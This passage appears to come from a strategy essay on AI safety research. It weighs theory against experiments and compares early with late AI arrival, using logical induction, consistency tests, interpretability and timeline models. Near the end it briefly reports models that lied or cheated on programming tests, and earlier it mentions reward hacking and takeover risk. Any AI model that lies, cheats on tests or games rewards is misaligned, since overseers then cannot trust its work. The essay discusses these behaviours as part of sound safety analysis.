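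This condition has many consequences. Suppose a statement is provable but the reasoner prices it below 90 cents forever. A trader could buy one share every day and gain at least 10 cents on each. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually raise the price. Garrabrant and colleagues used such arguments to show that a logical inductor learns many patterns in mathematics long before it can prove them, and forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. They also gave an algorithm that meets the condition, but it is far too slow for practical use. They called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and did not intend anyone to deploy it.

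Later theorists have taken the work seriously. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about logic. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) studies the related problem of how an agent should decide when it can't work out every logical consequence of what it knows.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tries to apply the idea of traders with limited abilities to language models. It looks for bets that would make money from a model's inconsistent answers. For example, if a model gives a claim a 60% chance in one format and 45% in another, a trader can buy a $1 bet on the claim at the lower price, sell it at the higher one and keep 15 cents whether or not the claim is true. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a trader could make guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per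 dollar staked. The problem was worst in the largest model, on facts it was unsure about.

Dragonevskiy then trained models to remove these opportunities. The profit available from a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy also rewarded accurate confidence. The method transferred only partly to the 7-billion-parameter model.

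*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests AI forecasters by looking for bets that would profit from their inconsistent probabilities. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on a question and its negation 58% of the time. A forecaster failed if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving two opposing outcomes a combined probability of 110%. It would be generous to count this as a practical success for logical induction, since the paper doesn't cite logical induction and the idea of detecting irrational beliefs by betting against them goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s.

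The theorem is still true and general ten years after it appeared in 2016, but it seems to have had little effect on how anyone builds or aligns AI systems. This supports the objection that generality does not make a theory useful. The objection would be stronger if Garrabrant and colleagues had promised a practical tool. They compared their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which nobody can run on a computer either, and a theory of that kind could still help someone who later has to design or check a reasoning system. Foundational ideas can also take more than ten years to become useful, but that is a long wait for people who expect transformative AI within fifteen.

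### Circuits in images and language

Interpretability research began with image models and moved to language models, so it is another test of whether early work applies to later systems. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described "circuits" in a network that classified photographs. In one circuit, detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels fed into a car detector, which responded strongly if the windows were at the top and the wheels at the bottom.

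Two years later, researchers found a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Some parts of the circuit detect that John's name appears twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes circuits as examples of the structure that networks gradually acquire in training.

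The idea of looking for small, understandable mechanisms inside a network transferred well to language models, even though the car detector itself is no use for understanding sentences. Olah's group had found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have the same problem, since one neuron can help represent many concepts and one concept can involve many neurons. Olah's team at Anthropic and other groups developed methods for separating the concepts.

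By 2024 and 2025, those methods had shown problems. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that techniques that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, and that different teams produced different maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually worked as well or better.

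The methods failed to transfer from small systems to large ones that existed at the same time, which is a reason to doubt results from simplified models even when nobody expects a new kind of AI. But researchers found the failure because they could try their methods on larger models. The same mistake could have gone unnoticed for much longer in a purely theoretical account of how networks represent concepts.

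### Methods, concepts, measurements and people

These cases suggest that some parts of the research carry over to later systems better than others. Specific methods needed frequent repair, and trained models, such as the scorer Anthropic had developed on chats, transferred worst. Concepts lasted longer, and knowing how a method tends to fail can be useful even after people stop using it. For example, Ibarz and colleagues saw reward hacking in Atari games in 2018, and it is still a reason that *What Broke & Why* prefers checkable rewards in 2026.

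Measurement tools have a mixed record of carrying over to later systems. Researchers used to score summaries with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. Training models to score well on ROUGE gave worse summaries than training them on people's comparisons of two summaries. Human comparisons had already worked for teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, and they later worked for training chatbots.

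A measure can also become misleading without anyone noticing. When Dragonevskiy tested the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, its answers sometimes looked almost perfectly consistent because it was nearly certain about everything. A model that assigns a probability of 100% to a false claim and 0% to its negation is perfectly consistent, even though it is completely wrong. Researchers who looked only at the consistency score would have overestimated how well the larger model's answers matched the truth.

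The skills researchers gain may carry over to later systems better than anything else their work produces. Jan Leike helped write the 2017 paper on robots and games, its 2018 successor, the 2022 paper on GPT-3 and the 2026 study of Claude. Olah moved from image models to language models and also worked on the 2026 study. Their experience of getting methods to work on real networks presumably helped each time, but their careers were unusually successful, and others may have learned skills that nobody needed later. If trained researchers are the longest-lasting result of the work, research on today's systems can be worthwhile even for someone who expects its findings to become obsolete. Theoretical research also trains people, but mainly in theoretical skills.

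### If the next systems work differently

All of these transfers happened within one broad paradigm, in which developers train large neural networks on a lot of data. People who expect transformative AI to come from that paradigm can be fairly optimistic about empirical work. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects it to come from there because, he argues, existing models are improving quickly and already speeding up the research that improves them. If they can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as his group expects, humans will have little time to develop anything fundamentally different first.

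Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that systems which predict the next word are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. Dragonevskiy describes the alternative as a system that predicts how an internal representation of the world will change, and uses those predictions to plan. One of LeCun's arguments is that small errors accumulate when a model writes one word after another. If each word has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer somewhere wrong, an answer of 1,000 words has only a 37% chance of staying right:

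0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

The calculation assumes that a model never notices and corrects its mistakes. Models that succeed on most software tasks that take a skilled person three hours must often notice and correct theirs, since those tasks involve far more than 1,000 words of work. This has weakened the argument, but a different paradigm could still overtake language models for other reasons, such as learning more from less data.

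If LeCun is right, much of the research on how to train language models would lose its value, but some would still be useful. A planning system that answers questions should still give consistent answers, as Dragonevskiy points out, so the betting test would apply to it. People could also compare two examples of its behaviour, as they did with simulated robots.

Some theoretical results would also stop applying after such a change. Dragonevskiy proves that a model trained perfectly to predict text can contradict itself when the text comes from people who disagree. Suppose 75% of formal writing supports a claim, while 75% of informal writing denies it. A perfect predictor will give the claim a 75% chance when someone asks formally and 25% when someone asks informally, and more data won't fix this. The result applies to any network design, but only if developers train the system to predict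 text, as they do now.

Studying particular machines can reveal laws that apply to very different ones, which is the best historical reason to hope that theory developed now will apply to later AI systems. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland compares present AI to the steam engines of the early 1800s, which engineers improved by tinkering. Sadi Carnot's study of those engines led to a limit on efficiency that applies to every heat engine, including those not yet invented at the time. Because Carnot had working engines to study, his example supports theory that starts from existing systems more than theory developed before there are any.

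The choice between experiments and theory depends on both the chance of a new paradigm and the chance that the theory will describe something people build. As a rough illustration, suppose an experimental result keeps 80% of its value if transformative AI comes from present methods and 20% if it comes from a new paradigm. A theory applies equally well in both cases, but has only a one-in-three chance of describing anything people build. If the two would otherwise be equally valuable, the experiment is the better choice unless the chance of a new paradigm is above 78%. If the theory instead has a 60% chance of describing something people build, it becomes the better choice once the chance of a new paradigm passes one in three. Nobody knows the right numbers, but showing that a new paradigm is likely isn't enough to show that theory is the better choice.

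Someone who expects transformative AI in 2060 should give a new paradigm a higher chance than someone who expects it in 2028, because there is more time for one to appear. But the number of years is becoming a worse guide to how much AI will change. If AI systems soon do most AI research, they could develop and adopt a new paradigm within months, and the systems of 2028 might then differ from those of 2026 as much as language models differ from programs that play Atari games.

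## How to weigh early against late arrival

Research suited to AI that arrives in 2028 may be of little use if AI arrives in 2060, and nobody knows which to expect. Preparing only for the most likely date is risky, because AI may still be more likely to arrive at some other time. Ord illustrates this with a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo held in early 2026. It implied a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later still. Someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely of these periods, would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

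Even a good estimate of the probabilities doesn't settle what to prepare for, because the same effort may do more good on one timeline than on another. The value of preparing for a timeline depends on both:

value = probability × leverage

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives in five years and an 80% chance that it arrives in twenty. Suppose also that a year of someone's work aimed at early arrival would lower the risk of catastrophe by five in a million if AI arrives early, and a year aimed at late arrival would lower it by one in a million if AI arrives late. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 in a million for work aimed at early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in a million for work aimed at late arrival. Early arrival is the better target, even though it is only a quarter as likely.

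### What an extra year of work adds

Cotton-Barratt built a model in 2015 to estimate whether early arrival has much more leverage than late arrival. In the model, "soon" meant within 20 years and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. Almost everyone at the time thought later arrival was much more likely.

The model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. If nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution needs, it may be about as likely to need between 100 and 1,000 person-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. Suppose the answer lies somewhere between 10 and a million person-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. There are five such ranges, so the chance that *x* person-years will be enough is:

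chance of success = log₁₀(*x*/10) / 5

This gives 40% for 1,000 person-years and 60% for 10,000. Every tenfold increase in work adds the same 20 percentage points, so each additional person-year adds less than the one before. One more person-year raises the chance of success by about 1 in 11,500 after the first 1,000, and by about 1 in 115,000 after the first 10,000. The value of an extra person-year is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work that people will have done by the time they need the solution.

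If AI arrives later, people will have had more years to work on the problem, and probably more money and more colleagues. An extra year of work now would then be a smaller share of the total. Cotton-Barratt also discounts present work for nearsightedness. Comparing the two cases gives:

value of soon work / value of later work = (*p*S / *p*L) × (*n*S / *n*L) × (*r*L / *r*S)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is the relevance of work done now, and *r* is the total work people will have done when AI arrives. S and L stand for soon and later. The last ratio is inverted because more total work makes an extra year less valuable.

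Cotton-Barratt then collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute:

| Ratio | Number of guesses | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by arrival, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

With the medians of the first three rows, the model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. In the model, an extra year of work aimed at early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much as one aimed at late arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival.

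### When work attracts more work

This calculation leaves out one of the main benefits of starting early, which is that work on a neglected problem can draw other people to it. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the opposite extreme. In it, past work on each problem drives exponential growth in the total. If someone adds 1% to the work done so far on a problem today, the total will still be 1% higher whenever AI arrives.

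Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small. The arrival date therefore stops mattering, and so does the amount of future work. What matters is how large an increase one person can make now, which is greater for the problem with less work behind it. The ratio becomes:

(*p*S / *p*L) × (*h*L / *h*S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Here *h* is the work done so far. Effort aimed at late arrival is now worth about 1.5 times as much as effort aimed at early arrival.

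Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The second model may appeal more to someone who believes that AI is far off, but it favors whatever attracts the most future work, which isn't necessarily theory. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people preparing for late arrival should aim largely to draw attention and further work to the problem, for example by encouraging people to consider careers in AI safety. Direct research, such as looking for ways to give an AI the right values, fitted early arrival better. Researchers short of time might also have to assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem only for that kind.

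This nearly reverses the usual association between long timelines and foundational research. A theorist can answer that good theoretical results also attract researchers, but would then have to compare theoretical work with other ways of attracting them.

### Running the model with newer forecasts

The guesses varied too much for the 3.3 figure to be very reliable. Taking the lowest answer to each of the first three questions gives a ratio of 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. Probably nobody held either combination of views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

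The probabilities have also changed a great deal since 2015. The 2026 expert panel's published dates imply, with some reading between them, about a 41% chance of AGI by 2046 and a 56% chance in the fifty years after that, if it arrives this century at all. A similar reading of Ord's timeline gives about 60% and 24%. The table keeps the 2015 medians for everything else:

| Probabilities from | Soon to later | First model | Second model |
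|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Expert panel in 2026 | 0.73 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Ord in 2026 | 2.5 | 38 | 7.5 |

Early arrival now outweighs late arrival in both models, even with the panel's fairly conservative dates. But this doesn't justify dropping all research that can't finish by 2028, since "early" means within twenty years, which is enough time for a fifteen-year research programme.

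The boundary that matters to most researchers today is closer, perhaps five years away. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving by then. Suppose it otherwise arrives in twenty years, and present work is equally relevant in both cases. The odds are then four to one against early arrival, so in the first model, early work is the better choice only if total work on alignment will be more than four times larger in twenty years than in five.

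Whether early or late arrival is the better target depends on how fast alignment work grows. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, to which many AI safety researchers belong, at 10–25% a year. If the total work on alignment grows by 10% a year, it will be 1.1¹⁵ ≈ 4.2 times larger after twenty years than after five, and the two cases are about equally good targets. At 25% a year, it will be 28 times larger, and early arrival is about seven times as good a target. AI systems that do alignment research could increase the later total much further, and a year of human work today would matter even less to the late case.

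All of these figures assume logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially. The assumption suits people who have no idea how hard alignment is, so someone already convinced that it is very hard can't adopt the results as they stand.

### What success is worth on each timeline

Cotton-Barratt's model treats preventing a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever it happens. Forethought argues that this is a mistake, because AI arriving at different times would arrive in different worlds, and some of those worlds have better prospects than others. The note compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work that aims to prevent AI from taking over, it counts leverage as:

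leverage = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

To estimate the second term, two researchers each guessed the chances of avoiding four other ways in which the future could go badly. These are one researcher's guesses, each made on the assumption that everything in the rows above has gone well:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
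| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and can trade with people who want other things | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

(The note gives 0.14 for the last figure, but the four guesses multiply to about 0.16.) The second researcher was much more pessimistic about values, and ended with 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%. Both found the 2035 scenario the most promising, 29% better than 2027 on the first researcher's guesses and 54% better on the second's. Forethought rounds this to 30–50%.

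The main drawback of the 2027 scenario is the risk that a small group seizes power during very rapid progress. For the 2045 scenario, it is the greater chance that China or another authoritarian country leads in AI. These are guesses about politics decades ahead, and the two researchers wrote that they might have ranked the 2027 scenario first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They thought the numbers mattered less than the general idea that someone choosing a timeline to work on should ask what else has to go well for the work to matter.

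If a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, preparing for the 2027 scenario would be better only if it lowered the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the differences in Cotton-Barratt's estimates of total work, which ran from 1.4 to 30. It would rarely change the decision of anyone whose skills clearly suit one timeline.

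Forethought's advice therefore depends on what a person has to offer. Researchers and policy experts who already know the field and can start at once should probably concentrate on short timelines, where skilled people would be scarcer than money. Funders should plan for arrival closer to 2035, because it would be hard to make good use of tens of billions of dollars before 2027. A longer wait gives them time to build organisations and a better chance to pay for AI systems to do research for an extended period before those systems become too powerful to control. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover should tentatively plan for 2045.

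A theorist may have the expertise of the first group but do a different kind of work. The advice to concentrate on 2027 applies only to people who can do something useful by then. A specialist whose only good idea needs ten years would have almost no influence in the 2027 scenario, unless AI systems could finish the work.

By design, the note leaves out how likely each scenario is. It also appeared in January 2026, ten months before Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Someone who now thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one would do better to prepare for 2027, even if that would lower the risk in the 2027 scenario by only 0.65 to 0.75 points, while preparing for 2035 would lower it by one point in the 2035 scenario.

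### Long projects on a wide timeline

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord starts from individual projects instead of the whole field. After finishing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, Ord had thought there was too little time to write another, since a book takes about five years from planning to having an effect. But on Ord's timeline, whose median is 2038, there is only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives in those five years. A new book would therefore keep 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later.

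By the same reasoning, longer projects lose more of their value. Interpolating between Ord's figures suggests that a ten-year project would keep about 55% of its value and a 25-year one about 36%. These are serious losses, but people's options often differ in value by more than a factor of three. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI.

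The calculation treats the payoff as arriving all at once, but a book or a new research field produces its benefits over many years, and AI could arrive partway through. If a project takes five years to complete and then produces equal benefits in each of the next ten, it keeps closer to 60% of its value than 80%. However, an unfinished theory may still have some value if AI can complete it, which would raise the figure for some foundational work.

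The result also depends heavily on whose timeline is right. A reader of Ord's essay put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, which would halve the value of the book project. The reader agreed that people should act on a wide distribution of timelines, but thought most should still concentrate on short ones, because work is easier to design for a world that resembles the present one and the risk is greater if AI comes soon. The reader also expected short-timeline work to be more useful if AI came late than long-timeline work would be if AI came soon.

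In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gave the same median and essentially the same 80% interval. He told the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that arrival within nine months was unlikely but impossible to rule out. He gave a wider range of losses than in the essay, saying that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value. He thought that a project with ten or a hundred times the impact of the alternatives would easily justify such a loss. Both the essay and the interview came before METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

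Few research projects are ten times better than anything else their author could do, and people are bad at identifying the ones that are. The argument is strongest for someone with a rare opportunity, such as founding a field that nobody else is about to found. It is much weaker for a doctoral student choosing between a theoretical and an experimental topic that seem about equally promising.

### Whether long-term work can wait

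One argument for preparing for early arrival first is that people can still do the long-term work later if AI turns out to be far away, but they can't go back and do the short-term work if it turns out to be close.

Suppose again that the chance of early arrival is 20%. Short-term work is worth 5 units if AI comes early, and a theoretical programme is worth 2 units if AI comes late. Starting the theory now has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Doing the short-term work first has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, plus whatever expected value the theory keeps after the delay. If the theory keeps all of its value, the total is 2.6. If it loses all of its value, the total is 1, and starting the theory now is better. The short-term work should come first as long as the theory would keep more than three-eighths of its value.

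Forethought agrees that many strategies help on a range of timelines, but points out that postponing long-term work sometimes has drawbacks. Recruiting students or building an AI safety community in China takes years, and extra money later won't fully make up for a late start. Soares made the same claim about the longest chains of theoretical work.

The same issue arises when a whole field divides its effort. Suppose the field has 100 units of work to assign now, and that future researchers will add 300 units if AI arrives late. With logarithmic returns, the best division is the one that gives both cases the same ratio of probability to total work. That means assigning 80 units to early arrival and 20 to late arrival:

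0.2 / 80 = 0.8 / (20 + 300)

Four-fifths of present effort goes to early arrival, which has a one in five chance, because future researchers would come too late to help with it. This is a precise version of hedging in Ord's sense, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify.

But the calculation treats later work as a full replacement for work done now. Some of it may come too late for research that needs a long sequence of steps. If only 50 of the 300 future units could replace present work, the best division would be 30 units for early arrival and 70 for late. The case for starting foundational work now depends much more on how much future work can replace present work, which nobody has measured, than on exactly when AI arrives.

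Another risk of postponing long-term work is never beginning it. Suppose the chance of AI arriving within the next five years stays at 20% for as long as it has not arrived. Someone who puts short-term work first this year will then have the same reason to do so next year. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are almost upon us, so waiting for it to clear won't help. A researcher who intends to switch later needs to decide in advance what would count as a reason to switch.

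A field can deal with this more easily than a person can, because different people can prepare for different dates. According to the summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommended in the July interview that individuals specialise while governments and the safety community ensure somebody covers each plausible period. People who can achieve something now should continue, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. A theorist can reasonably work on a project that would be useless if AI arrived in 2027, provided enough other people are preparing for that.

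In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat that outcome as the baseline. Hardly any single research project could avoid both problems, but a group of projects could.

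Fear of embarrassment can distort how people divide their effort between early and late arrival, in either direction. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that it kept people from preparing for early arrival. If AI had a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who spent twenty years preparing for that would have a 99% chance of looking foolish afterwards. By 2026 Ord worried instead that people avoided long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made the work obsolete. In both cases the likely regret is a poor guide, because it leaves out how much good the work would do if AI arrived when the work assumed it would.

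### Whether the date matters at all

John Wentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, argued that most of this weighing is unnecessary. He estimated that building, testing and deploying the best available alignment idea would take about 18 months, and probably less than six if all went well. If AI is further away than that, he said, researchers should be improving their basic understanding and looking for better ideas, by theory or experiment. The equivalent threshold for training new researchers is about five years. In his view, whether AI is 10, 30 or 100 years away hardly affects what anyone should do, though it may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival.

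Several readers disagreed. Daniel Paleka replied that if AI arrives within ten years, the first dangerous systems are much more likely to resemble current ones. This affects which research to choose, because interpretability methods for one kind of network might fail completely on another. Wentworth agreed that the design of the first dangerous system matters a great deal, but thought people should study what that design will be directly instead of through timelines. Adam Jermyn answered that design and timelines are hard to separate. For example, if the world lost the ability to make computer chips, AI would arrive later, and researchers would have time to invent different designs.

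Jacob Cannell argued that timelines also determine which contributions are still possible. Other people had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were building aircraft, so by then it was too late to influence flight by discovering them. On this view, if AI is less than ten years away, most of the important early theory already exists, and someone who needs five years of training before producing anything should not start a theoretical career. The analogy is weaker for alignment than for AI as a whole, because people may build a powerful AI system before they have the theory needed to align it, whereas an aircraft built without enough aerodynamics doesn't fly.

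Another reader, sudo, gave the example of defining agency, which might be very valuable but only after a long investment. Wentworth called this a crux of the disagreement. He expected most useful theoretical progress to come from solving problems that block many approaches at once, so that each solution would help some of them along the way. His own work on abstraction, for instance, began as a question about the theory of agents but might also help people build interpretability tools. If all good theory were like that, a theorist would have little reason to ask whether AI was 10 or 30 years away, because stopping early would waste only part of the work. If the value comes mostly at the end of a 25-year chain, as in Soares's model, whether the work is worth starting depends on whether AI is 10 or 30 years away.

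Wentworth's rule was easy to apply in August 2022, when most forecasters were confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. At the end of 2026, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher within about thirteen months, and Mowshowitz considers that a realistic possibility. By Wentworth's standard, timelines matter again, and some researchers should be putting the best existing alignment ideas into practice instead of looking for better ones. The 18-month threshold may be too long, however, since Wentworth agreed that faster implementation would shorten the period in which timelines matter, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

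## How extreme difficulty changes the weights

Cotton-Barratt's model assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that every tenfold increase in work helps equally. This suits someone who has no idea how hard alignment is, but not someone who is sure that it needs between 100,000 and a million person-years. For that person, going from 1,000 to 10,000 person-years adds nothing, because the total still falls far short, while going from 100,000 to a million raises the chance of success from zero to 100%. If the field will have done only 10,000 person-years of work before an early arrival of AI, this person has no reason to add more work for that scenario, however likely it is.

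Confidence that alignment is extremely hard can therefore shift effort towards preparing for AI to arrive at a later, less likely date. Merely being uncertain about the difficulty does not have this effect.

### The logistic success curve

Few people are sure of an exact threshold, so a smooth curve is more realistic than a sudden jump. Alignment researchers often talk about a "logistic success curve". It is shaped like a stretched S, almost flat where success is nearly impossible, steep in the middle, and flat again where success is nearly certain:

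P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here P is the chance of success, and *x* is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). Even odds correspond to an *x* of 0, and a 1% chance to about −4.6. Suppose a piece of work adds a small fixed amount to *x*. Its effect on the chance of success depends on the slope of the curve:

dP/d*x* = P(1 − P)

When the chance of solving alignment is plotted against its log-odds, the slope of the curve is 0.25 at a 50% chance, 0.21 at 30% and 0.0099 at 1%. Work that improves the log-odds by a given small amount therefore adds about 25 times as much to the chance of success at 50% as at 1%. Work that doubled the odds would raise a 30% chance to 46%, but a 1% chance only to 2%.

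The top of the curve is as flat as the bottom. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would turn out fine by default. People kept replying that even a 1% chance of failure was a reason to continue working on alignment. The essay's answer is that 1% of something huge is indeed still huge, but people should notice when their top priority has arguably become 100 times less important.

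*Success without dignity* puts the world somewhere in the steep middle. It argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries, and concludes that extra effort is especially valuable for that reason.

### The same timeline with two levels of difficulty

Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI arrives early and a 20% chance that it arrives late. Call work aimed at the first case early work and work aimed at the second late work. If a unit of either adds the same amount to the log-odds in its own case, its value is proportional to the probability of that case times P(1 − P):

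| Alignment is | Chance of success if AI is early | If AI is late | Value of early work | Value of late work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1% | 30% | 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0079 | 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.042 |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 90% | 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.192 | 0.2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.018 |

With invented numbers, late work might be better by about 5 to 1 if alignment is very hard, while early work is better by about 11 to 1 if it is moderately hard. This illustrates how two people with identical timelines who disagree about difficulty can have good reasons to prepare for different dates.

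People who believe AI is far off need this argument less. If the probabilities are swapped, so that late arrival has the 80% chance, late work is favored by 85 to 1 when alignment is very hard and still by 1.5 to 1 when it is moderately hard. Extreme difficulty makes the most difference to people who expect AI soon, because it gives them a reason to choose the same projects as people who expect it late.

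The table leaves out Cotton-Barratt's point that one person's contribution is a smaller share of the total work if AI comes late. Suppose a given percentage increase in total work always adds the same amount to the log-odds. If the total would be 4.2 times larger by the late date, as it would be after fifteen more years of 10% growth, the advantage of late work in the very hard case shrinks from 5 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. With 25% growth, the total would be 28 times larger, and early work would have the advantage by about 5 to 1, even though its chance of success is only 1%. Pessimism about alignment therefore favours the long term only if the better odds of success outweigh each person's smaller share of the work.

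### Preparing for the cases that people can win

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers the extreme case of a researcher who is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no available approach can reduce the risk in time. Near-term work is then useless by assumption, so the researcher should choose a bigger project that needs longer. A catastrophe will probably interrupt it, but a small chance of being useful is better than none. The essay lists recruiting researchers, building a research community and its infrastructure, and foundational work as projects that would still have some value. Its author doesn't hold this view, and recommends funding a variety of projects because some near-term ones may work.

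If alignment is both very hard and far off, slow projects make sense, but choosing theory over other slow projects takes a further argument. Some pessimists hold that findings about present models can't be trusted to generalise, because AI systems may change abruptly as they become more capable, for example once they begin to reflect on their own goals. Researchers would then need a theory of how an AI's internal workings develop, which they might complete if they had more time. But pessimism about alignment doesn't settle whether present findings will generalise. Pessimists can also prepare for the possibility that no one completes such a theory, by looking for ways to end the most dangerous period with highly specialised AI that is safe even if no one fully understands it.

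People in these discussions often call this way of choosing "playing to your outs". The phrase comes from card games such as *Magic: The Gathering*, in which an out is a card that would turn a losing position into a win. A player who is far behind gains nothing by losing more slowly, so they plan for the out to come up, even if it is unlikely. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends this attitude to alignment as a more motivating alternative to Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that humanity try to "die with dignity". It warns against betting everything on one clever scheme, but describes working on one of several things that must all go right as reasonable, even if the others probably won't.

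The comparison worried several readers because a *Magic* player can often work out which cards would win the game, but nobody knows all the ways alignment might succeed. One reader added that if one way to win is for the next few turns to go less badly than expected, ordinary good play is usually better than gambling on a rare card. Alignment may similarly turn out to be easier than the pessimist thinks. Someone who prepares only for AI to arrive late gives up that chance of success in the 80% of cases where it arrives early.

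Making one convenient assumption can also lead researchers to make others. Another reader recalled that Yudkowsky thought people could assume an unlikely but convenient fact about once before it became a bad idea. If a researcher assumes that AI will come late, that governments will cooperate and that a particular theory will work, and each has an independent 20% chance of being true, the researcher is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%.

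### How much doubt reverses the result

Let *q* be the probability that alignment is only moderately hard, in the sense of the table, and 1 − *q* the probability that it is very hard. Late work is the better choice if

0.042(1 − *q*) + 0.018*q* > 0.0079(1 − *q*) + 0.192*q*

This holds only while *q* is below about 16%, so a pessimist who is 80% sure that alignment is very hard should still choose early work. Early work is worth so much if alignment is moderately hard that a small chance of this outweighs a large chance of wasted effort. Greater pessimism about early arrival would barely change the threshold, which would rise only to 19% even if success were impossible in the very hard, early case.

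The kind of doubt matters as well. Suppose the alternative to "very hard" is that alignment is easy, with a 95% chance of success if AI comes early and 99% if it comes late. Early work adds little in that case because things will probably go well anyway, so the pessimist would need about 49% doubt before switching. Learning that many experts think alignment is easy therefore gives a pessimist less reason to switch than learning that many think it could go either way.

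One reader of *If no near-term alignment strategy* thought that no one could justify being more than 84% sure of its second premise, that alignment is very hard, because people had done almost no work on near-term approaches, rather than trying many and seeing them fail. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that putting alignment in the same class as P versus NP requires believing that most current work is useless for controlling superintelligent systems, and that the solution depends on some abstract advance that few people, if any, are pursuing. The essay finds this somewhat implausible, since safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions. Its guess is that alignment is 10–20% done and probably not on track to finish in time, which is worrying but doesn't make early work hopeless.

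### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The case for optimism rests mostly on how well companies have corrected their models. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, became nervous in early 2025, when developers were using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Some of the resulting models lied or cheated on programming tests. Leike wrote an internal memo about the danger, but says in *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, that the memo has not held up well.

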